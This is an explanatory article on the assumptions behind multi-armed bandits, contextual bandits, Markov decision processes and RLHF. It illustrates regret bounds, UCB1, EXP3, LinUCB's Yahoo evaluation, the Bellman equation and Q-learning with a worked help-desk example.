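# What bandits, deep reinforcement learning and preference-based fine-tuning assume about reward, feedback and state

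## Actions, rewards, states and feedback

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program chooses an action, receives a number called a reward that scores the result, and adjusts its later choices to collect more reward. In the simplest case, the multi-armed bandit, the program faces the same options every round, and its choices do not affect the next round. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines, each with its own unknown payout rate. Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to act in an environment that its actions change, such as a video game, where one move determines which moves are available next. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts without a score, so people compare pairs of outputs, usually two answers from a language model. A second network learns from these comparisons to give scores, and the language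 model then trains on those scores.

Bandits, deep reinforcement learning and preference-based fine-tuning use the same terms to describe their problems, but they make different assumptions about where the reward comes from, what the program finds out after acting, and whether its actions change the situation it faces next. A method that works well under one set of assumptions can fail badly under another, so it helps to define the terms with a single example first.

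### A help desk with two replies

A company's help desk receives complaints about wrong bills, and software answers each of them in one of two ways. Reply A is a quick fix: it credits the disputed amount and closes the ticket. Reply B repairs the cause, say a wrong tariff in the customer's account, which takes longer and annoys some people. Of the customers who get A, 60% are satisfied that day; of those who get B, 50%. (The figures are invented, and the software does not know them at the start.)

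The software is the learner, often called the "agent" in the literature. The two replies are its actions, which writers on bandits call arms. The reward is the number the learner should make large, here 1 for a customer satisfied today and 0 otherwise. The learner has no information about whether satisfaction today is what the company really wants. A policy is the rule by which the learner chooses, usually a probability distribution over actions. For example, "send A nine times in ten, otherwise B" is a policy that satisfies 59% of customers on average. The rule may also depend on what has happened so far. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy in general as a distribution over actions given the present situation and the whole history before it.

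Since the learner has to find out which reply is better, it will lose some reward along the way. Regret measures the loss. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, defines it as follows:

regret after T rounds = T × (mean reward of the best action) − (sum of the mean rewards of the actions played)

Over 1,000 complaints, a help desk that always sent reply A would expect 600 satisfied customers. One that sent B 200 times and A the other 800 times would expect 580, so its regret is 20. This equals the gap between the two replies' mean rewards, 0.1, multiplied by the number of times the learner sent the worse one. The formula uses mean rewards rather than the rewards received, so a run of unusually patient customers does not lower the regret. A good learner is usually required only to make its regret per round shrink towards zero as the rounds go on.

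The learner must explore, which means sometimes trying an action that does not look best so far, to learn more about it. Suppose reply A satisfies 60% of customers and reply B 50%, and the help desk's software sends each reply once, then always sends the one with the higher average. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the first customer to get A is dissatisfied and the first to get B is satisfied. A's average then stays at 0 while B's stays above 0, so the software sends B forever and satisfies an average of 100 fewer customers in every 1,000 than if it sent A. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, give a two-action example in which this "greedy" rule gets stuck on the worse action with probability one in four. Exploring also loses satisfied customers, an average of one for every ten times the software sends B to learn more about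 it.

### Context and state

Usually the software knows something about the customer before it replies. Such information is context, provided that the learner's earlier choices did not influence it. Say half of the complaints come from businesses and half from households, with these rates of satisfaction:

| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 50% | 60% |
| Households | 70% | 40% |
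| All customers | 60% | 50% |

A policy that sends B to businesses and A to households satisfies 65%, more than either reply does when everyone gets it. Its regret depends on the benchmark, and is negative against the best single reply but zero against the best policy that uses the context. A bandit problem with context is called a contextual bandit. According to Slivkins, the learner in this setting looks for the best mapping from contexts to arms rather than a single good arm.

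A contextual bandit assumes that the learner's actions do not influence which contexts it sees later. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that the actions affect the reward the learner receives but not the outside world, and that only the learner's beliefs about the rewards change as it learns. Standard examples meet this assumption by having each customer appear only once. In Slivkins's pricing problem, the customer either buys or doesn't and then "leaves forever". In the online shop in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), each interaction lasts one step, after which the customer checks out.

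The assumption is doubtful for a help desk. Reply A leaves the wrong tariff in place, so the customer may well return next month with the same complaint and less patience. Whether the fault persists is part of the state, meaning the learner's situation, which its earlier actions may have changed. If a customer's file says "Third complaint this year", that is context for a help desk that took over the account yesterday, but the same note is state for a help desk whose quick fixes brought the customer back.

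When customers return, a single reward doesn't measure what happens at later contacts. One customer's three monthly contacts with the help desk can be treated as an episode. Its horizon is the number of decisions, three, and its return is the sum of the rewards. A customer who gets reply A might be satisfied in the first month and dissatisfied in the next two, for a return of 1. A customer who gets reply B might be dissatisfied in the first month and satisfied in the next two, for a return of 2. If these cases are typical, a learner that maximises today's reward should send A, while one that maximises the return should send B.

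Many methods discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, the two returns become 1 and 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. Gazi and colleagues note that the factor can be read as the probability that the process continues for another step. A factor of 0.9 then corresponds to an effective horizon of 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten steps.

The example also assumes stationarity, meaning that the probabilities of reward and of passing from one state to another do not change over time. A customer can still grow angrier after each quick fix, as long as the chance of that is the same in December as in June. The assumption fails if, say, a competitor begins to offer instant refunds and customers come to expect them. Then 60% is no longer the right figure for A, and old records are no longer a reliable guide. Gazi and colleagues see this in digital health,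 where society and technology change within a few years and the relations between actions, states and rewards change with them.

### Three kinds of feedback

Suppose reply A would satisfy a customer and reply B would not. How much the help desk can learn from this case depends on the feedback it receives.

| Feedback | What the help desk records | What it still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Full: the rewards of all actions | A earns 1, B earns 0 | Nothing about this case |
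| Bandit: the reward of the chosen action only | A earns 1 (if it sent A) | What B would have earned |
| Comparison of two actions | A is better than B | Whether either reply was good enough |

Full feedback is rare where people are involved, because we can observe how a person responds to one action but not how they would have responded to another at the same moment. Slivkins gives the example of an investor who puts a dollar into one stock each morning and sees in the evening how every stock has moved. Some cases are intermediate. A shop that makes a sale at one price learns that the customer would also have bought at any lower price, but not whether they would have bought at a higher one.

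The help desk sends one reply and observes only the reaction to that reply. This is bandit feedback, and it is why the greedy rule can get stuck. With full feedback, the software would observe the reward of both replies each time, so A's average would recover from one unlucky customer even when the software wasn't sending A. Foster and Rakhlin therefore attribute the failure to the missing rewards, not to making decisions in sequence. *Bandits with Side Observations* (2018) states that the greedy rule, which always takes the action with the best average so far, keeps its regret below a fixed ceiling under full feedback, however long it runs, but that its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds under bandit feedback.

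In a comparison, a rater, a person who judges responses for training, reads the complaint and two replies and marks the better one. This covers two actions, whereas bandit feedback covers one, but it doesn't give either reply a numerical reward. If both replies would have left the customer furious, the rater can still pick the less bad one, and the record looks the same as if both would have done well. To infer rewards from these choices, a method needs an assumption about how a difference in reward affects the probability that one reply is preferred. The most common is the Bradley–Terry model. The rater is also often not the customer, and won't see the wrong tariff produce another wrong bill next month.

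### Replies from a language model

The help desk has so far chosen between two stock replies, but a language model writes its own. It is a neural network that reads a text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until it draws a marker that ends the reply. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the model is itself a policy, with an enormous number of possible replies instead of two. Its initial abilities come from pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token across a very large collection of text, mostly from the web. It learns grammar and a good deal of factual knowledge this way, and becomes able to continue almost any text plausibly.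 Pretraining alone does not make the network a help desk, because a plausible continuation of one customer's complaint may be another customer's complaint.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert contrasts this starting point with the random initial policy that is usual in reinforcement learning. He also notes that standard RLHF treats the complete response as one action with one score. The prompts come from a fixed dataset, and the response to one prompt does not determine the next prompt, so the horizon is one step.

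A learner that starts from a capable model has something to lose. If training pushes the policy too far in pursuit of a high score, it can damage what pretraining provided, so most RLHF methods keep track of the distance between the policy in training and the reference policy, which is the model as it stood before preference training. For the distance they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same set of actions it is

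KL(P‖Q) = sum over all actions x of P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x)),

that is, the average under P of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. (The definition in Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, has an integral in place of the sum, to cover continuous distributions as well.) Suppose the reference policy sends A and B half the time each, and training has moved the help desk to 90% A and 10% B. Then

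KL = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368.

The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Exchanging P and Q changes it to about 0.511, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. A policy that always sends A has a divergence of ln 2, about 0.693, from the even split. In the other order the divergence is infinite, because the even split sometimes sends a reply that the other policy never sends. RLHF puts the trained policy first and the reference policy second. A KL penalty then subtracts a multiple of the divergence from the reward, and a larger multiple penalizes the learner more for moving away from where it started.

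### Six questions for every setting

Foster and Rakhlin sort decision problems by whether the learner's choices affect the data it gets, whether it must generalise to cases or actions it has not met, and what kind of process produces the data. To cover human judgements and pretrained models as well, a somewhat different list is more useful. Its six questions apply to every setting, from slot machines to language models.

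1. Where does the reward come from? It may be the customer's own reaction, the output of a network trained on raters' comparisons, or the result of a program that checks whether the refund went through.
2. What does the learner observe? Besides the kind of feedback, this includes how much of the state it can see. A help desk can read a customer's messages but not the customer's patience.
3. Do actions change the state? They do if a quick fix today makes another complaint next month more likely.
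4. Is the world stationary, or do the odds of satisfying a customer drift?
5. What policy does learning start from? A random one and a pretrained language model are very different beginnings.
6. What is the yardstick of success? Candidates are the best single action, the best policy, and the model as it was before training.

A contextual bandit is a special case of a Markov decision process (the formal model of a problem with states) with a horizon of one. In the diagrams of Gazi and colleagues, the bandit lacks the arrow from each action to the next state. Learning from preferences changes the feedback and can be used in either setting.

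## 1933 to 2012: bandits, where actions leave the world unchanged

William R. Thompson wrote the first paper on the multi-armed bandit in 1933, long before the problem had that name. He was interested in medical trials. A doctor has two treatments for a disease, does not know which works better, and has to choose one for the next patient based on the results from earlier patients. Learning which treatment is better can mean giving some patients the worse one, so it matters how quickly the doctor's choices shift towards the better one.

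Thompson's rule, now known as Thompson sampling, covers treatments that either work or fail. As Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) describe it in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, the rule keeps a probability distribution over each treatment's unknown success rate, starting with one that makes every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. Before each choice, it draws one rate at random from each distribution and picks the treatment with the highest draw. It then uses the result to update that treatment's distribution by Bayes' rule. Suppose the help desk has sent reply A 80 times and satisfied 48 customers, and has sent B 20 times and satisfied 10. B then has about a 20% chance of getting the higher draw and being sent to the next customer. If A is better, the two distributions narrow and separate as results come in, and B is sent less often.

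The rule came without a proof, and Agrawal and Goyal first proved in 2012 that its regret grows only logarithmically. *Bandits roaming Hilbert space* (Lumbreras Zarapico, 2025) reports that the rule often does better in practice than methods with stronger guarantees.

### The stochastic bandit

Herbert Robbins gave the problem its standard form in 1952. This is the stochastic bandit, and it assumes the following:

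- Each arm has its own probability distribution of rewards, unknown to the learner, which never changes.
- Each reward is a fresh draw from the chosen arm's distribution, independent of everything that happened before.
- Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Later work often asks only for light tails, meaning that very large rewards are extremely rare.
- The learner gets bandit feedback, and gets it before it has to choose again.

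Under these assumptions, past choices affect only the learner's records. The environment supplies the reward, and the learner takes it as given.

### The least regret possible

Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that a learner in this setting can't stop paying for information. For rewards of 0 or 1, their result is that regret after T rounds eventually grows at least as fast as

ln T × sum over the worse arms of (gap to the best arm) / KL(worse arm ‖ best arm),

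where the divergence compares the two arms' distributions of rewards. At the help desk, with success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, it is

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.0204.

The gap is 0.1, and 0.1/0.0204 ≈ 4.9, so regret grows at least like 4.9 × ln T. That comes to about 34 dissatisfied customers over 1,000 complaints and 68 over a million. (The theorem concerns the limit of large T, so these figures are only a guide.)

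The bound applies to strategies that do reasonably well on every problem of this kind, meaning that the expected number of times they choose a worse arm grows more slowly than any positive power of T. Without this condition the theorem would be false, because software that always sends A happens to have no regret at this help desk.

The proof compares two help desks. Reply A satisfies 60% of customers at both, while B satisfies 50% at the first and 61% at the second, where it is the better reply. Only the results of sending B can distinguish the desks. After s such results, a typical record from the first desk is about e^(−0.025 s) times as probable at the second, where 0.025 is the divergence between rates of 0.5 and 0.61. Software that stops sending B after too few trials at the first desk would therefore also stop too early at the second, with a probability that falls more slowly than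 1/T. Over T rounds, the expected number of wrong replies at the second desk would then grow like a power of T, which the condition rules out. The software therefore has to try B at least about ln T / 0.025 times at the first desk. Lowering B's rate at the second desk from 61% towards 60% gives the bound.

Arms with similar rates take longer to distinguish. With rates of 0.60 and 0.59, the factor rises from 4.9 to about 48, but each mistake adds only 0.01 to the regret, so the total over 1,000 complaints cannot exceed 10. If the gap can take any value, the best achievable worst-case regret for K arms is of order √(K × T), according to Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi.

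### UCB1 and where its proof uses the assumptions

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer published a simple rule in 2002 whose regret grows logarithmically. UCB1 (UCB stands for upper confidence bound) tries each arm once and then always chooses the arm with the highest index:

index = average reward so far + √(2 × ln t / n),

where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times the learner has chosen that arm. The square root is an allowance for uncertainty. It shrinks as the learner tries the arm and grows slowly while the learner neglects it.

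After 100 complaints, with 80 replies A averaging 0.60 and 20 replies B averaging 0.50, the indices are

A: 0.60 + √(2 × 4.605 / 80) ≈ 0.94

B: 0.50 + √(2 × 4.605 / 20) ≈ 1.18

The software sends B. If B's average stays at 0.50, it sends B 29 times in a row before A's index is higher again. With the same records, Thompson sampling would have had only a 20% chance of sending B to the next customer. B's index also exceeds 1, the highest possible satisfaction rate, so the allowance is crude. KL-UCB, a later refinement, replaces it with one based on the KL divergence and comes arbitrarily close to the Lai–Robbins constant for rewards of 0 or 1.

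The proof that UCB1 works is short. If the software sends B in round t although A is better, at least one of these must hold:

1. A's index is below A's true success rate.
2. B's average exceeds B's true rate by more than the allowance.
3. The software has sent B fewer than 8 × ln T / gap² times.

If none of the three held, A's index would be above A's true rate and B's would be below it, so the software would have sent A. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average of independent, bounded draws is far from its mean, gives each of the first two events a probability of at most 1/t³. Summed over all rounds, these probabilities allow only a handful of mistakes on average. The third can hold only until the software has sent B the number of times given above.

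The argument depends on each of these assumptions. Hoeffding's inequality needs independent rewards within a known range. If 20 complaints all come from customers of one faulty exchange, they may provide little more information than a single complaint, and the allowance will be far too small. The fixed distribution lets the software pool old and new results in one average. If the distribution changes, the 80 results for A may describe last year's customers, yet A's allowance will still be small because there are so many results. Immediate feedback keeps the indices up to date. If the company learned of each customer's satisfaction a month late, B's index would stay highest and every customer that month would get B. Because earlier replies do not change what a later reply earns, the twentieth result for B has the same distribution whenever the software collects it.

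For the help desk, the resulting guarantee is a regret of at most 80 × ln T + 2. Over 1,000 complaints that is about 555, which exceeds the worst possible regret of 100. The bound falls below the worst possible regret only after about 7,100 complaints, and even then it is about sixteen times the Lai–Robbins figure. UCB1 usually does better than its guarantee, but a logarithmic bound can still be uninformative at the scale of a real trial.

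An older and simpler rule, ε-greedy, sends a random reply with a small probability ε and otherwise the one with the best average. With ε fixed at 0.1, the help desk would send B at random to one customer in twenty forever, so its regret would grow in proportion to T. Auer and his co-authors showed that regret becomes logarithmic if ε shrinks at the right speed. Choosing that speed requires a lower bound on the gap between the arms, which the learner cannot know at the start, and performance falls off quickly if the bound is poor.

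### Rewards without a fixed distribution

The adversarial bandit problem makes no assumption about how rewards arise, except that they lie between 0 and 1. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi compare it to a rigged casino whose owner sets every machine's payout in every round, possibly with malice. Whatever sets the rewards is called the adversary or opponent.

No deterministic rule, such as UCB1, can cope with it, because an opponent who can predict the next reply can make that reply fail and the other one succeed. After 1,000 complaints, the software has satisfied no customers. Exactly one of the two replies would have worked each time, so the numbers of customers satisfied by always sending A and by always sending B add up to 1,000. The better of these two policies would therefore have satisfied at least 500.

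The remedy is to choose at random, so that the opponent knows the probabilities but not the reply. EXP3, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and Schapire published in 2002, works with losses (1 minus the reward) and repeats three steps:

1. Draw an arm from the current probabilities.
2. Divide the observed loss by the probability with which the arm was drawn, and add the result to that arm's estimated total. The other arms get nothing added.
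3. Make each arm's new probability proportional to e^(−η × its estimated total), where η is a small step size.

The division makes up for the missing feedback. If the software sends B one time in ten, it counts each observed loss from B tenfold, so the estimate is right on average. For two replies and 1,000 complaints, the recommended η is about 0.026. If the first customer gets A and is dissatisfied, A's estimated loss becomes 1/0.5 = 2, and the probability of sending A drops from 50% to 48.7%.

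With K arms, EXP3's expected regret against the best single arm is at most √(2 × T × K × ln K) if the opponent fixes the rewards without regard to the learner's choices. For the help desk, this bound is about 53 over 1,000 complaints and 1,665 over a million. Dropping the assumption of fixed distributions adds surprisingly little to the worst-case regret, which is already of order √(K × T) for the stochastic bandit. The difference is much larger when there is a clear and stable gap between the arms, because regret can then grow logarithmically in the stochastic bandit, while EXP3's guarantee does not improve.

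The standard of comparison, the best single reply, is also weaker than it looks. Suppose reply A satisfies all of the first 500 customers and none of the next 500, while reply B does the reverse. Using either reply throughout satisfies 500 customers, so satisfying about 447 is enough to meet EXP3's guarantee. A help desk that switched from A to B after the first 500 customers would have satisfied all 1,000.

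When rewards drift, it makes more sense to compare the learner with a sequence of arms that may switch a limited number of times. The variant EXP3.S has such a guarantee. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) uses a form of it that implies a regret bound of roughly √(s × K × T), apart from a logarithmic factor, against sequences with s switches. The learner can therefore cope with a few abrupt changes, such as a competitor's new refund policy. But if customers' tastes change every hundred complaints, s grows in proportion to T, and so does the bound.

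### Heavy tails

The adversarial bandit still assumes that rewards fall within a known range. That holds when a help desk counts satisfied customers, but it may not when the company counts the money each customer spends that day. Most customers spend nothing, and a few business accounts place enormous orders. One large order can raise a reply's average for a long time, while a better reply can look worthless because no large order has followed it yet.

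UCB1's allowance is valid for the plain average only if extreme rewards are rare enough. The usual condition is that rewards are sub-Gaussian, meaning their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. If only the variance is known, the standard error bound for the average (Chebyshev's inequality) is about 23 times as wide as the sub-Gaussian bound when each is allowed a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing.

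Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*, solved this by changing only the estimate of the mean. One of their estimators divides an arm's rewards into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. A single enormous order then distorts only one block's average and barely moves the median. Another estimator leaves out rewards above a threshold that rises as data accumulate. With such estimators, a finite variance is enough for regret of order (ln T)/gap, the same order as for bounded rewards, a result Bubeck and colleagues found remarkable.

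An infinite variance does make the problem harder, and no estimator can avoid it. Their proof uses arms that pay rarely and hugely. In one instance, reply A brings in 25 with a probability of 0.8% and reply B brings in 25 with a probability of 0.4%, and both otherwise bring in nothing. The means are 0.2 and 0.1, so the gap is 0.1, just as it was between satisfaction rates of 0.6 and 0.5. But the divergence between the two arms is now only 0.0012, and regret must grow like 81 × ln T instead of 4.9 × ln T, because hundreds of customers can go by without a single informative result. (This particular pair has a finite variance. The difficulty comes from a learner that must also be prepared for much rarer and larger payments, with no common limit on the variance.)

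These methods replace one assumption with a milder one. *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Heavy Tailed Rewards* (2020) points out that the estimators need a bound on the size of the tails as an input. A company that has never seen its largest possible order can only guess at that bound. *Bandit algorithms* (2020) adds that in practice one can't be certain that no arm has heavy tails. It offers a method that works whether or not an arm has them, but the regret is slightly more than logarithmic.

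### An opponent who reacts

In all of these cases, the rewards available in a round don't depend on what the learner did earlier. That changes if customers talk to each other. Suppose that after a quick fix (reply A), the next customer arrives so annoyed that neither reply satisfies them, while after a repair (reply B), either reply satisfies the next customer. Either reply also satisfies the very first customer. Out of 1,000 customers, software that always sends A satisfies only the first, while software that always sends B satisfies all of them. Yet the regret of always sending A, computed round by round in the usual way, is zero, because B would have done no better with any of the customers as they arrived.

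In 2012, Arora and colleagues pointed out that ordinary regret is flawed when the opponent reacts to the learner's actions. It compares the learner with someone who plays different actions while the opponent goes on responding to the original ones, which could never happen. An algorithm can even lower its regret by "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad", which it does by finding an action that provokes the opponent into making every alternative equally bad.

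They proposed policy regret instead:

policy regret = (reward from always playing the best single action, with the opponent reacting to that action) − (reward the learner earned).

In the example this is 999, as it should be. When the opponent doesn't react, the two definitions agree.

Opinions differ on whether ordinary regret is meaningful against an adaptive adversary. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call its interpretation ambiguous, but they see a use for it in game theory, where equilibrium also means that no player would gain by acting differently if the others did not respond. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) finds no natural interpretation for it in this setting. The stricter view seems right for a company that wants to know what would have happened under another policy, because its customers would have responded to the change.

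Low policy regret is not always possible. Arora and colleagues consider an opponent who looks only at the learner's first action and punishes the learner forever if it was one particular choice. Suppose the software starts with A half the time, and starting with A loses every later customer. Its expected policy regret is about T/2, whatever it does after the first round.

The learner can do better if the opponent's memory is limited to the last m actions. It can then repeat each action for a block of more than m rounds and pass the average result to an ordinary algorithm such as EXP3 as if the block were one round. Early in each block the opponent is still reacting to the previous action, but the remaining rounds show what the current action earns when repeated. With EXP3 the policy regret grows as T^(2/3), compared with √T for ordinary regret. For the help desk, with a million complaints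 and a memory of one customer, blocks of about 47 replies give a policy regret bound of roughly 43,000. Arora and colleagues had no lower bounds to compare with this result, so they could not tell whether the T^(2/3) rate was necessary.

One could also treat the last m replies as a state and learn which reply to send in each, but with two possible replies and a memory of ten customers there are already 1,024 states. Using blocks avoids that growth because the learner is compared only with policies that always send the same reply, but this leaves out policies that switch between replies. If the best policy alternates between A and B, low policy regret against always sending A or always sending B doesn't show that alternating is better.

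### Contexts and the Yahoo experiment

Using context raised the help desk's satisfaction rate from 60% to 65% while still assuming that actions leave the world unchanged. The learner could run a separate copy of UCB1 for each type of customer, but with a thousand characteristics, almost every customer is a separate type. So the learner has to apply what it learns from one customer to similar ones.

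Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, do this by assuming that an arm's expected reward is a weighted sum of the customer's features. Their algorithm, LinUCB, estimates the weights for each arm by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) and chooses the arm with the highest

index = x·θ + α × √(xᵀ M⁻¹ x).

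Here x is the list of features, θ the estimated weights, and M the identity matrix plus the sum of x xᵀ over all earlier customers who got this arm. The square root is large when few of those customers resembled the present one, and α scales it.

With two features, one marking businesses and the other households, LinUCB amounts to a UCB rule for each group, with averages pulled slightly towards zero. Suppose the software has sent B to 24 businesses, of which 15 were satisfied, and to 3 households, of which 1 was. The estimates are 15/25 = 0.60 and 1/4 = 0.25, and the allowances are α/√25 and α/√4. With α = 1, B's index is 0.80 for a business and 0.75 for a household. With overlapping features, such as company size and length of contract, a result from one customer changes the estimates for many others. But if expected rewards are not close to a weighted sum of the features, the allowance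 no longer covers the error. Li and colleagues note that methods without the linear assumption either have weaker guarantees or may need computing time that grows exponentially with the number of features.

Li and colleagues tested LinUCB on the front page of Yahoo, where a panel highlighted one news article from a pool that editors refreshed every hour. The reward was 1 if the visitor clicked on the article and 0 otherwise. During May 2009, Yahoo's software chose the article at random for a random sample of visits and logged the visitor's features, the article and whether the visitor clicked. Li and colleagues tuned each algorithm on 4.7 million of these visits from 1 May and evaluated it on about 36 million from 3 to 9 May. They condensed more than a thousand facts about each visitor, including age, location and reading habits on Yahoo's sites, into five numbers that measured how closely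 the visitor resembled each of five groups, and added a constant as a sixth feature.

They ran the algorithms on this log instead of on live visitors. Because of bandit feedback, the log does not record whether a visitor would have clicked on a different article. Li and colleagues' replay method goes through the log visit by visit and shows the algorithm only the visitor's features and the available articles. If the algorithm picks the logged article, the visit counts and the algorithm learns whether the visitor clicked. Otherwise, the method discards the visit. Because the logged article was chosen uniformly at random from K articles, the method keeps each visit with probability 1/K, whichever article the algorithm picks. The kept visits are therefore a fair sample, but the method needs about K logged visits for each one it keeps.

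To mimic a realistic deployment, they divided the traffic into two parts. In the first, the algorithm explored, and in the second, the page showed the article with the highest estimated click rate. The table gives click rates in the second part, as multiples of the rate for random articles. For the last column, the algorithms could learn from only 1% of the data.

| Algorithm | Uses visitor features | All data | 1% of data |
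|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | no | 1.596 | 1.234 |
| UCB | no | 1.594 | 1.354 |
| ε-greedy with a linear model | yes | 1.769 | 1.262 |
| UCB run separately in five visitor groups | yes | 1.781 | 1.398 |
| LinUCB, separate weights for each article | yes | 1.795 | 1.382 |
| LinUCB, some weights shared by all articles | yes | 1.730 | 1.482 |

The paper's main result is a gain of 12.5%, from 1.596 to 1.795. Most of it comes from the visitor features, since ε-greedy with the same linear model already gains 10.8%. A policy that ignored the visitor but knew every article's overall click rate in hindsight reached only 1.615. The confidence bounds matter more when data are scarce. With 1% of the data, LinUCB with separate weights for each article beats the corresponding ε-greedy by almost 10%. Sharing weights between articles helps further, because a new article benefits from clicks on older ones.

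Each figure in the table comes from a single run, so small differences are unreliable. For example, in the exploring part of the traffic, ε-greedy run separately for each visitor group scored higher with 10% of the data (1.284) than with 20% (1.119), although less data should not help.

### Why contexts must not depend on earlier actions

The replay method is unbiased only if visits are independent draws from one distribution, unaffected by what the page showed before. In a second paper, *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010), Li, Chu and colleagues acknowledge that a changing pool of articles breaks part of this assumption, since visits then come from different distributions. They found the method very stable in practice and in good agreement with live tests, but did not formally analyse the case of a changing pool. They also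 warn that for some algorithms the estimate is right on average but does not become more accurate as the log grows.

News readers come close to meeting the condition. The same person may return, and the reading habits among the features could reflect articles that Yahoo showed earlier, but one headline probably changes little about the next visit. At a help desk, a reply can affect whether the customer has to complain again. If a log of random replies were replayed to evaluate a policy that always repairs the cause, many customers in the log would be on their third complaint because they got a quick fix twice. That policy would never have produced those complaints, yet the replay would count the policy's results on them.

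Live learning has the same problem. Suppose each account files one complaint a month, which is new if the help desk repaired the last fault and a repeat if it did not. Reply A leaves the fault unrepaired but satisfies 60% of customers with a new complaint and 30% with a repeat. Reply B repairs the fault but satisfies only 50% and 20%. LinUCB, with the type of complaint as its context, would correctly learn that A satisfies more customers in both cases and would send A almost every time. From the second month on, nearly all complaints would be repeats, so about 30% of customers would be satisfied. Always sending B would satisfy 50%.

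LinUCB would have almost no regret by the usual measure, because it gives nearly every customer who arrives the reply more likely to satisfy them. More data would not change its choice, since its estimates are already accurate. Its index has no term for the next complaint that a reply causes, and adding one requires a model in which actions change the state.

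## 1957 to 1999: Markov decision processes, where actions have later consequences

Richard Bellman described such a model in 1957 under the name "Markovian decision process". A Markov decision process (MDP) has five parts:

- a set of states
- a set of actions
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′
- a reward r(s, a) for each action in each state
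- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1

The notation assumes stationarity. It also assumes the Markov property, because P(s′ | s, a) does not depend on earlier states or actions. A bandit is an MDP with a single state.

Suppose that reply A earns the help desk an average reward of 0.6, but the customer finds the same mistake on the next bill and leaves for good. Reply B earns 0.5, and the customer stays and writes again next month about another bill. A bandit learner sends A because it compares only the immediate rewards. A Markov decision process also counts later rewards. Here it has two states, "customer" and "gone", and the second never earns anything. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, always sending B is worth 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 + … = 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, while sending A is worth 0.6. B is better whenever 0.5/(1 − γ) exceeds 0.6, which is true for any γ above 1/6, so a company that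 cares about next month only a fifth as much as about today should still send B.

### The Bellman equation

Let Q*(s, a) be the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The Bellman optimality equation relates these values to each other:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × (max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′)).

For a customer of the help desk, Q*(A) = 0.6 and Q*(B) = 0.5 + 0.9 × max(Q*(A), Q*(B)). If A had the higher value, Q*(B) would be 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.04, which is more than A's 0.6. So B has the higher value, and solving Q*(B) = 0.5 + 0.9 × Q*(B) gives Q*(B) = 5. Once the software has these values, it can choose the best reply without looking ahead, by picking the one with the highest Q*.

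Value iteration solves the equation by starting with a table of zeros and repeatedly replacing it with the values that the right-hand side gives. The first sweep gives A 0.6 and B 0.5, the same comparison that a bandit learner makes. The second raises B to 1.04, and B stays ahead from then on. The values settle because the rewards don't depend on the table, so errors in the table affect the result only through the value of the next state, which the equation multiplies by 0.9. Each sweep therefore shrinks the largest error by at least a tenth, and B's value is within 0.01 of 5 after 59 sweeps. Chen and colleagues point out that the number of sweeps needed depends on the discount factor and the desired accuracy, not on the number of states (although each sweep takes longer when there are more).

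With a fixed horizon, the best reply can also depend on how many contacts remain. If a customer will move abroad after three contacts, the help desk should send B twice and then A, for an undiscounted return of 1.6, because losing the customer after the last contact doesn't reduce the return.

### Q-learning

Value iteration requires the transition probabilities, and the company doesn't know how many customers a quick fix drives away. It could estimate them from its records and then run value iteration on the estimates, which is the model-based approach. Christopher Watkins proposed a model-free alternative, Q-learning, in 1989. After each step from state s to s′ with reward r, it changes one entry of the table:

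Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)) − Q(s, a)].

Here α is a step size between 0 and 1. Suppose the table holds the immediate averages, 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, and α is 0.1. A customer gets reply B, is satisfied and stays. The term in brackets is 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 1.04, so B's entry rises to 0.604, above A's. The formula contains no transition probabilities because whether each customer stays is a random draw from them, and over many customers these draws average out to the sum in the Bellman equation.

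The update uses the best next reply in the table, even if the software sends a different one. Q-learning can therefore learn the value of the best policy from a log of random replies, if the log records the state.

Watkins and Peter Dayan published a proof in 1992 that the table converges to Q* with probability one. Besides bounded rewards and an MDP that stays the same, the proof needs the following:

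1. There are finitely many states and actions, and the table has a separate entry for each pair.
2. The learner tries every action in every state infinitely often.
3. The step sizes for each entry add up to infinity, while their squares have a finite sum. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on qualify.

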